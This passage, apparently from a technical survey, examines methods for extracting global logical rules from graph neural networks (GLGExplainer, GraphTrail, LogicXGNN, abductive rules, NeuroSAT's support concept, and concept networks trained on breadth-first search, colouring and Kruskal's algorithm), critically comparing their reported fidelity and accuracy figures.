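Fidelity has a slightly different meaning here because it compares the original network with the entropy network, not with the formula. Formula accuracy is strict because a graph counts as wrong if it satisfies no class's formula or more than one.

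The perfect purity on Mutagenicity is weaker evidence than it seems because the method used only two clusters there, one for nitro groups (NO₂) and one for "Others". The "Others" cluster is perfectly pure even if its pieces share nothing except that they match no known group. The resulting formula is that a molecule is mutagenic if it has a nitro group. Purity also tends to depend on the number of clusters. On BAMultiShapes, it rose from 42% with two clusters to 91% with eight, while fidelity barely changed (93% and 95%). So a formula can match a network's predictions well even when its concepts are mixtures that no single name would fit.

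### Concepts from the network's own computation

*GRAPHTRAIL* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) objects that GLGExplainer depends on a tool that looks at one graph at a time. GRAPHTRAIL's method derives candidate concepts from how a graph network computes. In a network with *L* layers, a node's final vector depends only on the node and what it can reach in *L* steps. The node's computation tree contains all paths of up to *L* steps from it, with their common beginnings merged. Two nodes with the same tree always get the same vector, so a dataset has at most as many candidate concepts as nodes.

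GraphTrail ranks these trees by their Shapley values, a measure from game theory of how much each player contributes to a team. For *p* trees and a function V that scores the network when it may use only the trees in a set S, the value of tree *i* is

ψ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (*p* − |S| − 1)! / *p*! ] · ( V(S ∪ {*i*}) − V(S) )

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain *i*. Suppose the score is 1 with both of two trees and 0 otherwise. Each tree then has a value of 1/2, although neither is useful alone. This suits rules such as "a house and a grid", where one shape by itself settles nothing. The number of sets is too large to try them all, so GraphTrail samples them.

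An evolutionary search then looks for a formula that combines the top-ranked trees using AND, OR, NOT and XOR. It minimises the number of disagreements with the network plus a penalty for length. The formula is fitted to the network's predictions, but the Shapley scores measure performance on the correct labels, so a tree that explains a systematic mistake could rank too low to be included in the search. The ranking still helps overall. On BAMultiShapes, fidelity was 86% with the top-ranked trees and 54% with randomly chosen ones.

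*LOGICXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as the shape of a node's neighbourhood, ignoring features, combined with a short code for the node's final vector. A decision tree finds which entries of the pooled graph vectors best predict the network's output, and at what thresholds. Each node's code then has a 1 or a 0 for each of these entries, depending on which side of the threshold its own value falls. A graph has a concept if any of its nodes has that combination of shape and code. A second decision tree, which takes the concepts as inputs, gives the formula for each class.

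The codes mean little to a reader, so LogicXGNN fits further decision trees that translate them into input features. In an example from Geng and colleagues, two concepts have the same shape but different codes, and the trees translate this difference into the type of the central node, which is A in one concept and B in the other. The class formula in that example reduces to "some node has exactly two neighbours".

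LogicXGNN builds its rules only from training graphs that the network classifies correctly, which favours the rule behind the data over the network's mistakes. Geng and colleagues report that at a tree depth of 10, LogicXGNN fully recovers the rule of BAMultiShapes, which they write as (H ∧ W) ∨ (H ∧ G) ∨ (W ∧ G), with letters for house, wheel and grid. But this formula is also true of graphs with all three shapes, which belong to class 0 in the dataset. It matches the mistaken rule that GLGExplainer found in the network it explained.

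### Why the fidelity figures disagree

Each team that tested an earlier method got lower scores for it than its inventors had. Geng and colleagues also changed the measure to data-grounded fidelity, which applies a formula to the subgraphs a reader would see, not to clusters or trees inside the method. It averages over the classes and counts a graph as wrong if the formulas assign it no class or more than one. The table shows fidelity in percent.

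| Method | Who measured it | BAMultiShapes | Mutagenicity | NCI1 (anticancer activity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLGExplainer | Azzolin and colleagues | 96 | 81 | – |
| GLGExplainer | Armgaan and colleagues | 48 | 62 | 57 |
| GLGExplainer | Geng and colleagues, data-grounded | 31 | 39 | 10 |
| GraphTrail | Armgaan and colleagues | 87 | 72 | 72 |
| GraphTrail | Geng and colleagues, data-grounded | 80 | 66 | 60 |
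| LogicXGNN | Geng and colleagues, data-grounded | 83 | 81 | 74 |

For Mutagenicity, Armgaan and colleagues trace the drop to PGExplainer's code, which leaves out training graphs that lack the chemical groups already known to matter. This biases the local explanations towards the expected answer, and they suspect that test data leaked too. When they included all the graphs, the explanations became more varied and the scores fell. They also inspected random members of the clusters and found quite different graphs in the same cluster. For the other datasets, they could not reproduce the local explanations, and GLGExplainer's developers did not reply when they wrote to them.

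The networks being explained differed, though. The original network for BAMultiShapes had a test accuracy of 99%, while those in the GraphTrail comparison had at most 94%. One of these, a graph attention network, reached only 50%, yet GraphTrail's fidelity for it was 100% and GLGExplainer's was 93%. A network that gives every graph the same answer would produce such figures if the classes are about equal in size. An explanation of such a network can easily reach high fidelity without describing anything about graph structure.

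A related problem affects GraphTrail's data-grounded scores. GraphTrail produces a formula for one class and assigns all other graphs to the second class. If the displayed subgraphs are chemically impossible, they match no molecule, so every molecule is assigned to the second class. On BBBP, a dataset about which molecules enter the brain, none of GraphTrail's subgraphs was valid, and its score was 50%. Geng and colleagues also show a GraphTrail formula for Mutagenicity with no valid subgraphs. That example is unusually bad, since 61.9% of GraphTrail's subgraphs on that dataset are valid according to their table.

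### Rules from abductive explanations

An abductive explanation is a set of input values that guarantees a prediction whatever the other inputs are, and that loses this guarantee if any value is removed. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) builds rules from such sets for a simple graph convolution (SGC), a graph network without nonlinear steps between its layers. In the main datasets, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, the features are the words present in each paper, and the task is to predict a paper's subject.

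Because the network is linear, each word in each nearby paper adds a fixed amount to the score of every class. Let δ be the amount by which one such word favours the predicted class over a rival. If the explanation S fixes some words as present and leaves the others open, the smallest possible lead over the rival is

margin(S) = Σ_(in S) δ + Σ_(outside S) min(0, δ)

An open word that helps the predicted class counts as absent, and one that hurts it counts as present. Suppose three words contribute +3, +1 and −2. The procedure starts with all three and tries to remove each in turn. Without the first, the margin would be 1 − 2 = −1, so the procedure keeps that word. It can remove the other two, because keeping only the first guarantees a margin of at least 3 − 2 = 1.

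To get rules for the whole network, Cavalcante and Rocha drop the neighbours' identities and keep only their distances. A typical concept is "the word *gene* appears in this node's explanation, in a paper one citation away". They train one decision tree on these concepts to reproduce the network's predictions. They also run LogicXGNN on the same network and limit both methods' trees to a depth of 12.

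| Dataset | Network accuracy (%) | Abductive rules: fidelity (%) | Number of rules | LogicXGNN: fidelity (%) | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (synthetic) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 6 | 100.0 | 4 |
| Cora | 74.4 | 90.7 | 77 | 78.6 | 318 |
| Citeseer | 61.7 | 83.5 | 72 | 76.6 | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9 | 99.9 | 31 | 69.7 | 153 |

The ten most widely applicable abductive rules covered 79.8% of Cora, compared with 34.6% for LogicXGNN's top ten. But Cavalcante and Rocha point out that the global rules have no explicit guarantee of sufficiency. The guarantee holds for each node's own explanation, but is lost when the method drops the neighbours' identities and fits a tree. The guaranteed explanations are also long, with a median of 32 word occurrences on Cora and 292 on PubMed.

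The comparison has a more serious weakness. Applying a rule to a test node requires that node's explanation, and computing the explanation requires the network's prediction for the same node. The rule's inputs therefore already contain information about the answer. With two classes, a single word in the explanation would be enough to identify the prediction. Removing a word with a negative δ never changes the margin, so the procedure always removes it, and every word that remains favours the predicted class. With three or more classes, a remaining word must favour the predicted class over at least one rival, which is still a strong hint. LogicXGNN worked from the network's features without this information. The 90.7% on Cora thus measures how well a tree can recover a prediction from that prediction's explanation, which is easier than predicting the network's output for a new paper.

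The network accuracy on PubMed is 99.9%, far above the accuracies on the other two citation datasets, and Cavalcante and Rocha do not explain the difference. They also ran LogicXGNN on a task for which its developers had only sketched an extension, so it may not have performed at its best.

### A known heuristic in a satisfiability network

Some networks keep a provisional solution in memory and improve it step by step, so their concepts may describe this solution as well as the input. Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied one such network, NeuroSAT, in *Concept Learning in the Wild*. NeuroSAT works on Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of variables or negated variables. NeuroSAT was trained only to answer yes or no, on formulas with 10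 to 40 variables, but an assignment can be read from its internal vectors.

The concept they looked for is support, which satisfiability algorithms had long used. A variable supports a clause if it is the only one that makes the clause true. If *x*, *y* and *z* are all true, then *x* supports *x* ∨ ¬*y* ∨ ¬*z*. Changing a variable makes every clause it supports false, so a variable that supports many clauses is probably set correctly, and one that supports none can change without making any clause false.

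Shoham and colleagues ran NeuroSAT for 500 steps on satisfiable formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables. They then looked for the directions in which its 128-number vectors varied most, and two directions accounted for about 98% of the variation. For each known concept, they computed its true value from the formula and the current assignment and checked whether position along these directions matched:

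- **Assignment.** The sign of the first direction gives a variable's value. A variable and its negation received contradictory values in only 2% to 7% of cases.
- **Majority vote.** A common starting point for hand-written algorithms is to set each variable to the form in which it appears most often. NeuroSAT's assignment after one step was identical to this.
- **Support.** Distance from zero along the first direction rises with support. On formulas with many clauses per variable, 81% of the cases with zero support and 76% of those with a support of one fell in the expected range. The ranges for two and three overlap, so the network separates low from high support but not the exact counts.

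NeuroSAT encoded support less well in failed runs. For a support of one, the share in the expected range fell from 76% in successful runs to 60% in runs that ended close to a solution and 43% in runs that ended far from one. Shoham and colleagues take this as a sign that the network needs the concept. But a failed run could also have disordered vectors for some other reason, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations. Because the researchers chose the concepts from the literature, their test was also unlikely to find new ones.

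Another test examined backbone variables, which have the same value in every solution. When NeuroSAT solved a benchmark formula, it never placed these variables in its zero-support range. This adds only limited evidence, because a backbone variable must have some support in any solution, so the result follows if the network encodes support correctly.

From these findings, Shoham and colleagues wrote NeuroSAT as an explicit procedure. It starts from the majority vote, computes the support of every variable during the first 30 steps, and from step 31 changes one variable at a time, choosing those with low support more often. They say it captures the network's guiding principles but is not an exact copy, and it differs greatly from the network. In the first 30 steps, the network changes tens of variables per step and moves closer to a solution, and they make no claim about what guides it there.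 Afterwards, it changes fewer than two per step on average. The procedure is therefore most specific about the stage in which the network changes the fewest variables per step. Shoham and colleagues do not report how often the procedure makes the same changes as the network.

They tested whether support is useful. WalkSAT, an algorithm from the 1990s, repeatedly changes a variable in a clause that is still false. A version that prefers variables with a support of zero or one converged about 1.5 times faster, but NeuroSAT was faster still. They also trained a much simpler network to imitate NeuroSAT's internal vectors. On the hardest random formulas, the simpler network solved 16% and NeuroSAT solved 43%, according to their appendix, although they describe the two networks' success rates as identical.

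### Surrogates and the network's own reasoning

The formulas for graph networks in this section come from surrogates, which are simpler models fitted to imitate the original and may reach its answers in a different way. In GLGExplainer, the entropy network receives only the pieces that PGExplainer selected, not the original network's node vectors. If PGExplainer drops something the network relies on, no formula can include it. GraphTrail stays closer to the computation but has to translate its trees back into subgraphs. If all nodes have the same features, a node in a triangle has the same tree as a node in a ring of six, because each has two neighbours, which have two neighbours in turn. As Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge, replacing one such subgraph with another gives a different formula with identical fidelity. Test data therefore cannot show which of the two is the right explanation.

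One way to avoid this is to build the concepts into the network, as Georgiev and colleagues did. A defender of surrogates can reply that this creates a new network and leaves the one already in use unexplained. Built-in concepts may not be trustworthy either, as the doubts about the bird attributes in LogicCBMs showed. A surrogate can also reveal something true and unexpected about the original network, as GLGExplainer did with the three shapes.

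Measuring a formula's fidelity to the network requires no correct labels, so an analyst can generate as many new graphs as computing resources allow, including rare combinations, and look for cases where the two disagree. A formula that passes this test is a good tool for predicting what the network will do, even if it doesn't reproduce the network's reasoning.

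## Formulas recovered from networks trained on graph algorithms

Formulas extracted from networks trained on classical algorithms can be checked against textbook rules, whereas nobody knows which formula a method should find for molecules or hospital records. Georgiev and colleagues (AAAI 2022), whose study supplied the breadth-first search example, trained graph networks to imitate three algorithms and compared the extracted formulas with the known rules. The algorithms generated the data, so the labels contain no noise and the researchers could compute the true value of every concept at every step. The rules also hold for graphs of any size, so researchers can train networks on small graphs and test them on much larger ones.

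Ordinary algorithms can already search a graph. Researchers train neural networks on these algorithms because the networks may still work where an algorithm's preconditions fail, or where a new task has too little training data of its own. According to Georgiev and colleagues, only one earlier team had tried to explain such a network, using a tool that explains one example at a time and needs a new optimisation for each.

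### Three algorithms and their concepts

Breadth-first search has two concepts, *visited* (V) and *visited neighbour* (N). If every node has an edge to itself, the rule is just N.

Parallel colouring gives every node a colour that none of its neighbours has. The study uses a heuristic that Jones and Plassmann published in 1993. Every node starts with a random priority between 0 and 255, and neighbours never have equal priorities. At each step, all uncoloured nodes with a higher priority than all their uncoloured neighbours simultaneously take the first colour that none of their own neighbours has. There are five colours and seven concepts: *is coloured* (C), *has priority* (P) and, for each colour, whether a neighbour already has it (S₁ to S₅).

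Kruskal's algorithm finds a minimum spanning tree, a set of edges that connects all the nodes with the lowest total weight. It goes through the edges from lightest to heaviest and adds each one unless the edges already chosen connect its two ends. To track which nodes are connected, it groups them into sets and merges two sets whenever it adds an edge between them. The three concepts describe edges, not nodes: *lighter edges visited* (L), *both ends in the same set* (J) and *already in the tree* (M).

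| Algorithm | Correct rule for one step | Continue while |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | Visited if N | some node has ¬V ∧ N |
| Parallel colouring | A coloured node keeps its colour. An uncoloured node with priority takes the first unseen colour, for example colour 3 if ¬C ∧ P ∧ S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ ¬S₃ | some node has ¬C |
| Kruskal's algorithm | In the tree if M ∨ (L ∧ ¬J) | (fixed number of steps) |

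Georgiev and colleagues chose the concepts by looking at which properties each algorithm uses, and the network learned how to combine them. How much the network has to learn depends on the algorithm. In breadth-first search with self-edges, only three combinations of V and N are reachable, so the data can distinguish only 2³ = 8 yes/no rules. In Kruskal's algorithm, L and J are always true for an edge in the tree, which leaves five reachable combinations and 32 distinguishable rules. Colouring has up to 96 reachable combinations, assuming a coloured node never has priority, and six possible outputs for each (five colours and "uncoloured"). Recovering the colouring rules is therefore much better evidence for the method than recovering the breadth-first search rule.

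### The network and its training

At each step of the algorithm, the network computes its output in four stages:

1. The encoder combines a node's current state *x*, such as its visited mark, with the vector *h*′ that the node kept from the previous step: *z* = encode(*x*, *h*′).
2. The processor sends messages along the edges. Each node takes the largest value it receives in each position and combines the result with its own vector, which gives a new vector *h*.
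3. The concept layer turns the two vectors into concept values between 0 and 1: *c* = σ(decode(*z*, *h*)), where σ is the logistic function.
4. The output head computes the node's next state from the concepts alone: *y* = *f*(*c*).

Taking the largest value suits a concept like N because one visited neighbour is enough to make it true. The vector *h* also passes to the next step, so the extractor can retain information that no concept represents.

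For Kruskal's algorithm, Georgiev and colleagues built the extractor from two existing designs. One finds the lightest edge that the algorithm has not yet considered and supplies L. The other maintains the sets of connected nodes. A concept layer combines the vectors from both to predict J and M.

A separate stopping network, which does not use the concepts, determines whether to continue. The encoder and processor run once more on the current step's outputs to give an idea of the next state, and the stopping network combines the resulting node vectors into a probability. Averaging the vectors did not work well enough because a single node can determine whether the algorithm continues, so the stopping network uses an adapted version of PrediNet, a layer designed to represent ANDs of simple statements.

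During joint training on concepts, outputs and stopping decisions, the network received the algorithm's correct state at the start of each step, a technique called teacher forcing. Training lasted 500 passes through the data for breadth-first search, 3,000 for colouring and 100 for Kruskal's algorithm. The researchers repeated each experiment five times.

The colouring data do not contain every combination of the task's seven concepts, so the researchers added an L1 penalty on the weights of the output head. After 2,000 passes, they removed every concept whose outgoing weights had an L1 norm less than half the largest, as in the μ network of Ciravegna and colleagues.

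The formulas come from a software library that implements the truth-table methods described earlier. Its inputs are the head's weights, the concepts predicted for the training data and the correct labels, so a formula that matches the textbook rule does not by itself establish that the head follows that rule.

### Searching for a stopping rule

Since the stopping network has no concepts, it has no truth table either. Georgiev and colleagues searched the training data for a rule of the form "continue while some node has this combination". For each step *j* of each training graph, let τ_j be 1 if the algorithm continues and 0 if it stops, and let U_j be the set of concept combinations found among the nodes after the step. A candidate rule consists of a set *I* of concepts and a required value T(*i*) for each of them. It passes if

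for every *j*: τ_j = 1 ⟺ some *c* in U_j has *c*_i = T(*i*) for all *i* in *I*

The search tries every candidate, and if several pass, it keeps the one with the fewest concepts. For each concept, a candidate can require it to be true, require it to be false or ignore it. With *k* concepts this gives 3^*k* − 1 candidates, leaving out the one that ignores everything, or 8 for breadth-first search and 2,186 for colouring.

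Suppose a search starts at node *a* of a chain *a*–*b*–*c*, and a fourth node *d* has no connection to the others. The nodes then have these values of V and N:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | yes |
| After step 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no |

Of the eight candidates, only ¬V ∧ N is present after the first step and absent after the second. Without node *d*, the shorter candidate ¬V would also pass, and the formula search would select it. But that rule would never stop on a graph with nodes that cannot be reached from the starting node. The researchers' training data included disconnected graphs, which explains why the formula search found the general rule. For colouring, it found ¬C, which means that the algorithm continues while some node is uncoloured.

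The researchers describe this extraction as unsupervised because nobody had to label concepts for whole graphs. But it uses the correct stopping decisions rather than the stopping network's output, so the rule describes when the algorithm stops, not necessarily when the network does. The condition also has to hold without exception, so one wrong label could eliminate the right rule. That isn't a problem with data from a deterministic algorithm, but it would be with real measurements. Kruskal's algorithm has no learned stopping rule, since it takes one step per edge.

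### Data and scores

The training graphs for breadth-first search and colouring had 20 nodes. Those for Kruskal's algorithm had only 8, because graphs of 20 nodes required too much memory and time. All test graphs had 20, 50 or 100 nodes.

- **Breadth-first search:** 700 training graphs of seven types, including ladders, grids, trees, random graphs and loosely connected clusters.
- **Colouring:** 800 training graphs in which every node has exactly five neighbours.
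- **Kruskal's algorithm:** 2,000 training graphs of four types. The researchers left out trees, where every edge belongs to the answer, and types that may be disconnected.

Mean-step accuracy is the average over all steps of a run, and last-step accuracy covers only the final output. The ordinary network in the table has no concept layer. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Task | Score | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
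|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | All scores | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Colouring, mean-step | Ordinary network | 99.09 | 98.74 | 97.92 |
| | Concept network | 99.71 | 99.23 | 98.92 |
| | Formulas | 99.71 | 99.24 | 98.93 |
| | Concepts | 99.85 | 99.60 | 99.45 |
| Colouring, stopping | Ordinary network | 98.79 | 96.79 | 95.08 |
| | Concept network | 99.61 | 99.02 | 98.59 |
| | Formula | 99.51 | 99.02 | 98.48 |
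| Kruskal, mean-step | Ordinary network | 96.75 | 95.41 | 94.68 |
| | Concept network | 96.93 | 95.86 | 95.27 |
| | Formulas | 96.79 | 95.77 | 95.25 |
| | Concepts | 97.91 | 97.21 | 96.80 |
| Kruskal, last-step | Ordinary network | 93.70 | 90.10 | 86.69 |
| | Concept network | 94.00 | 92.20 | 91.29 |
| | Formulas | 93.70 | 91.92 | 91.15 |
| | Concepts | 99.56 | 99.49 | 97.09 |

The concept layer did not reduce accuracy on any of the three tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the concept network, because it also learned from the true concept values, which give additional information about how the algorithm works. Replacing the output head with formulas hardly reduced accuracy. Georgiev and colleagues put the largest difference between formulas and network at 5–6%, but in their tables it never exceeds 0.3 percentage points.

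On Kruskal's algorithm, the concept network's last-step accuracy falls from 94.0% at 20 nodes to 91.3% at 100, and the ordinary network's falls to 86.7%. A likely reason is that errors accumulate, since in testing the network continues from its own earlier outputs, and an edge added by mistake merges two sets that should be separate. Larger graphs also take many more steps. A ladder graph with 8 nodes has 10 edges and therefore 10 steps, while one with 100 nodes has 148. At an error rate of 8.7%, about 13 of those 148 edges would be wrong at the end, and one wrong edge is enough to make a minimum spanning tree incorrect.

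The concept accuracy for the last step of Kruskal's algorithm is hard to reconcile with the formula accuracy. At 20 nodes, concept accuracy is 99.56%. Each edge has three concepts, so at most 3 × 0.44% ≈ 1.3% of edges can have a wrong concept. The extracted formulas give the right answer whenever all three concepts are right, so they should be wrong on at most 1.3% of edges, but they are wrong on 6.3%. The two scores therefore cannot have been computed on the same edges in the same way, and the published definitions do not explain the difference. The mean-step scores do not have this problem.

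### The extracted formulas and the correct rules

For breadth-first search, all five runs gave the formula N for "visited" and ¬V ∧ ¬N for "not visited". The self-edges make the ¬V unnecessary, but the formula is still correct.

The formulas for Kruskal's algorithm are also correct for every reachable combination. All five runs gave (J ∧ ¬M) ∨ (¬L ∧ ¬M) for edges outside the tree. For edges in the tree, four runs gave

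(L ∧ J ∧ M) ∨ (L ∧ ¬J ∧ ¬M)

and one gave the shorter (L ∧ M) ∨ (L ∧ ¬J). The two versions disagree only when L and M are true and J is false, meaning that an edge is in the tree but its ends are in different sets. The algorithm never produces this situation, but a mistake by the extractor can. The shorter formula then keeps the edge, as the textbook rule would. The longer one drops it, and since the formula for edges outside the tree doesn't apply either, the edge belongs to no class.

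Colouring is where regularisation made a difference. Without the L1 penalty and pruning, the formulas reached a mean-step accuracy of 99.55% at 20 nodes, but many of them did not match the rules. These are two of the mismatches, next to the formulas from the regularised networks:

| Output | Without regularisation | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoloured | (¬C ∧ ¬P ∧ ¬S₅) ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬P ∧ ¬S₁ ∧ ¬S₂ ∧ S₄ ∧ S₅) (one run) | ¬C ∧ ¬P (all five runs) |
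| Colour 5 | (¬C ∧ P ∧ S₂ ∧ S₃ ∧ S₄ ∧ ¬S₅) ∨ (C ∧ S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ S₃ ∧ S₄ ∧ ¬S₅) (two runs) | (¬C ∧ P ∧ S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ S₃ ∧ S₄) ∨ (C ∧ ¬P ∧ S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ S₃ ∧ S₄) (all five runs) |

A node stays uncoloured if it has no colour and doesn't have priority (¬C ∧ ¬P). The left-hand formula for this case fails when a waiting node sees colours 1 and 5. Such nodes are uncommon, because a node only takes colour 5 when it sees all four other colours. The left-hand formula for colour 5 lacks S₁ in its first term. If a node with priority sees colours 2, 3 and 4 but neither 1 nor 5, it should take colour 1, but this formula assigns it colour 5.

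With regularisation, all the formulas were correct in four of the five runs. In the fifth, the formula for colour 2 had an extra term, ¬C ∧ P ∧ ¬S₂ ∧ ¬S₃ ∧ S₄. This term wrongly assigns colour 2 to a node with priority that sees colour 4 but not colours 1, 2 or 3.

The accuracy scores do not show these improvements. At 100 nodes, the unregularised formulas scored slightly higher, 99.22% against 98.93%, although the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Wrong formulas can score this well because the test data almost never contains the cases they get wrong, so the errors were found only by comparing the formulas with the known rules.

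For colour 2, two of the five unregularised runs gave the same formula that Georgiev and colleagues count as correct in the regularised networks. Their summary that the unregularised formulas do not match the rules is therefore too harsh for some of them.

Even the correct colouring formulas differ from the algorithm in how they handle a node that already has a colour. The algorithm keeps the colour, but the output head cannot do this because the concept C records only that a node has some colour, not which one. The formulas instead work the colour out again from the neighbours. For example, a coloured node with a neighbour of colour 1 but none of colour 2 must have colour 2. This always gives the right answer because a node takes the first colour that none of its neighbours has, and no neighbour takes that colour afterwards.

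### An unused concept and a critical one

Two further checks concerned individual concepts. The first used the decision trees that Georgiev and colleagues fitted to the true concepts and labels. Every leaf contained examples of a single class, so the concepts were sufficient to determine the output. The colouring tree never used S₅ (*color5Seen* in their notation), which they describe as a "bug" that the tree helped them find.

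The concept S₅, that a neighbour has colour 5, is redundant only as long as five colours are enough. A node that sees colours 1 to 4 must then take colour 5, so there is no need to check whether a neighbour has it. Regularisation removed this check, which the training data did not require but other graphs might. A node with five neighbours could in principle see all five colours and need a sixth, although the researchers set the limit at five neighbours to make this unlikely. The regularised formula would then give the node colour 5, the same as one of its neighbours. In three of the five unregularised runs, the formula for colour 5 was correct and also included ¬S₅, so it would not make this mistake.

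The second check concerned P (*hasPriority*), one of the hardest concepts for the colouring network to learn. To predict it, the extractor has to compare a node's priority, which it receives as a binary number, with the priorities of all uncoloured neighbours. During training, the accuracy of almost all concepts dropped repeatedly, at the same times as the accuracy of P. The researchers suspected that P was the cause, so they trained an "oracle" network that always received P's true value. The accuracy of the concepts was then almost perfect.

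An error in P spreads because it changes the order in which nodes are coloured. Suppose nodes A and B are each other's only neighbours and A has the higher priority, so A should get colour 1 and B colour 2. If the extractor wrongly gives B priority, the two colours are swapped, and in a larger graph this may change the colours of their other neighbours too. The result can still be a valid colouring, but both nodes count as wrong because their colours differ from the algorithm's. The accuracy scores therefore measure how closely the network matches one particular run of the heuristic, and they may understate how often it finds a valid colouring.

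The oracle result also suggests that most of the remaining errors come from comparing numbers rather than from the logical rule. Formula accuracy alone could not show this, because it combines errors from both sources.

### Rules that need arithmetic

Georgiev and colleagues state that their method does not cover shortest-path algorithms. These algorithms compute a node's distance as the minimum, over its neighbours, of the neighbour's distance plus the length of the connecting edge. A formula over yes/no concepts cannot add lengths or output a distance. Colouring and Kruskal's algorithm also compare numbers, but there the extractor does the comparison and passes on the result as a single concept.

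Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, cite the 2021 study as a reason to interpret such networks and present a design that can run Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. Every node and edge is in one of a fixed number of states, and numbers such as edge lengths are stored separately. The network can use the numbers only to pick the smallest or largest one, and it can change them only through switches that are either 0 or 1. For the number *s*_ij on the edge from node *i* to node *j*, the update is

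new *s*_ij = inc + keep · *s*_ij + push · *s*_i

where *s*_i is the number stored at node *i*. If an edge has length 3 and node *i* is at distance 4, setting keep and push to 1 and inc to 0 gives 7, the length of the path through *i*. The network learns when to set the switches, and the fixed formula does the addition. This keeps the learned part discrete even though the task involves arithmetic.

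Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained their network on graphs with at most 16 nodes and report perfect scores on test graphs with up to 1,600 nodes for six tasks, including breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm. Like the earlier study, they used the algorithm's intermediate states as training labels. But they set the number of steps to match the real algorithm's, so the network did not have to learn when to stop.

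Other work has changed the output head or the task. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) presents a network that generates a logical rule and applies it to the concept values to make its prediction, so the rule cannot disagree with the prediction. *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (2026) adds a concept layer to networks that classify whole graphs, such as molecules and social networks. These tasks have no reference algorithm to compare with.

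*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) uses no concept labels. A small network moves over a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and learns from recordings of an expert program that does the same. The recordings include what the program reads, writes and does next, but not its internal states. Networks trained to add numbers of at most three digits still worked on numbers with 5,000 digits, the longest tested. Papazov and colleagues then converted the networks into finite-state machines, tables that list the action and the next state for each combination of state and symbol.

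Written addition needs only such a table, because each column depends on two digits and a carry. Discrete rules can therefore handle arithmetic if it is done in many small steps. However, the states in the table have no names chosen in advance, so a reader has to work out that a certain state means "carry the one".

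## How a wrong formula can score highly

In the colouring experiment, formulas that matched the textbook rules and formulas that didn't had almost the same accuracy, so the score did little to tell them apart. In general, a high score supports a formula only to the extent that a wrong formula would have been unlikely to reach it. Bayes' rule puts this into numbers. Call a formula correct if it gives the reference algorithm's output on every reachable combination, and let H be the event that it scores highly, say at least 99%. Then

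P(correct | H) = P(H | correct) · P(correct) / [ P(H | correct) · P(correct) + P(H | wrong) · P(wrong) ]

Here P(correct) and P(wrong) are the probabilities before the test. Suppose a correct formula has only a 95% chance of scoring highly, because errors in the predicted concepts sometimes lower its score. The table gives the probability that a high-scoring formula is correct.

| Chance that a wrong formula scores highly | If P(correct) was 10% | If P(correct) was 50% |
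|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 95% |
| 50% | 17% | 66% |
| 95% | 10% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the test changes nothing. Georgiev and colleagues argue that a formula with high accuracy probably represents the algorithm. They assume that the chance in the left-hand column is low, but they don't estimate it. This chance is higher for an extracted formula than for one written at random. Extraction methods fit formulas to data and drop terms that don't improve accuracy, so the wrong formulas that remain mostly score well.

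### Combinations missing from the data

With *k* concepts there are 2^*k* combinations, and a formula for one output makes each of them true or false. If the data contain *m* combinations, a formula can fit all of them and still give any value to the other 2^*k* − *m*. The number of yes/no functions that fit perfectly is therefore

2^(2^*k* − *m*)

The seven colouring concepts have 128 combinations. Suppose the data contain 90 of them. A function can give any output for the other 38 and still fit the data perfectly, so 2^38 functions fit, about 275 billion. Of those 38 combinations, 32 are unreachable because a coloured node never has priority, so a formula's output for them doesn't matter. The other 6 are reachable, and there are 2^6 = 64 ways to fill them in, only one of which agrees with the algorithm on all 6. If the test data contain the same 90 combinations and the extractor makes no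 mistakes, the 63 wrong versions also score 100%, so P(H | wrong) is 1.

Collecting more data of the same kind will eventually turn up rare combinations, but it can take a lot. The 800 training graphs for colouring have 16,000 nodes in total, recorded at every step, and Georgiev and colleagues still warn that some combinations may not appear. They also observed that short, general rules require more and more data as the number of concepts grows. If the procedure that generates the graphs excludes a combination, more data from it will not include that combination either.

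### Dependent concepts in breadth-first search

Because of the self-edges, which Georgiev and colleagues added to help the network retain a node's own information, *visited* (V) never occurs without *visited neighbour* (N). Three combinations remain:

| V | N | Correct output | Formula N | Formula V ∨ N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both formulas are correct in every row, so data from these graphs can't distinguish them. Without the self-edges, V is true and N is false for the starting node before the first step, so formula N wrongly excludes it. The extracted formula for "not visited", ¬V ∧ ¬N, is also false for this node, so the extracted formulas would assign it to no class.

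How much this error lowers the score depends on how one runs the test. In this example, the search starts at *a* in a chain *a*–*b*–*c* without self-edges. The table shows each node's visited marks when N runs on its own earlier outputs.

| | Correct marks (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Marks from formula N |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| After step 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| After step 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
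| After step 3 | (finished) | 0, 1, 0 |

The marks keep alternating. Some unvisited node always has a visited neighbour, so the search never stops. If each step starts from the correct marks instead, N is wrong in only one of six cases, at node *a* in step 1. A formula that fails completely as an algorithm can therefore score highly on this kind of test.

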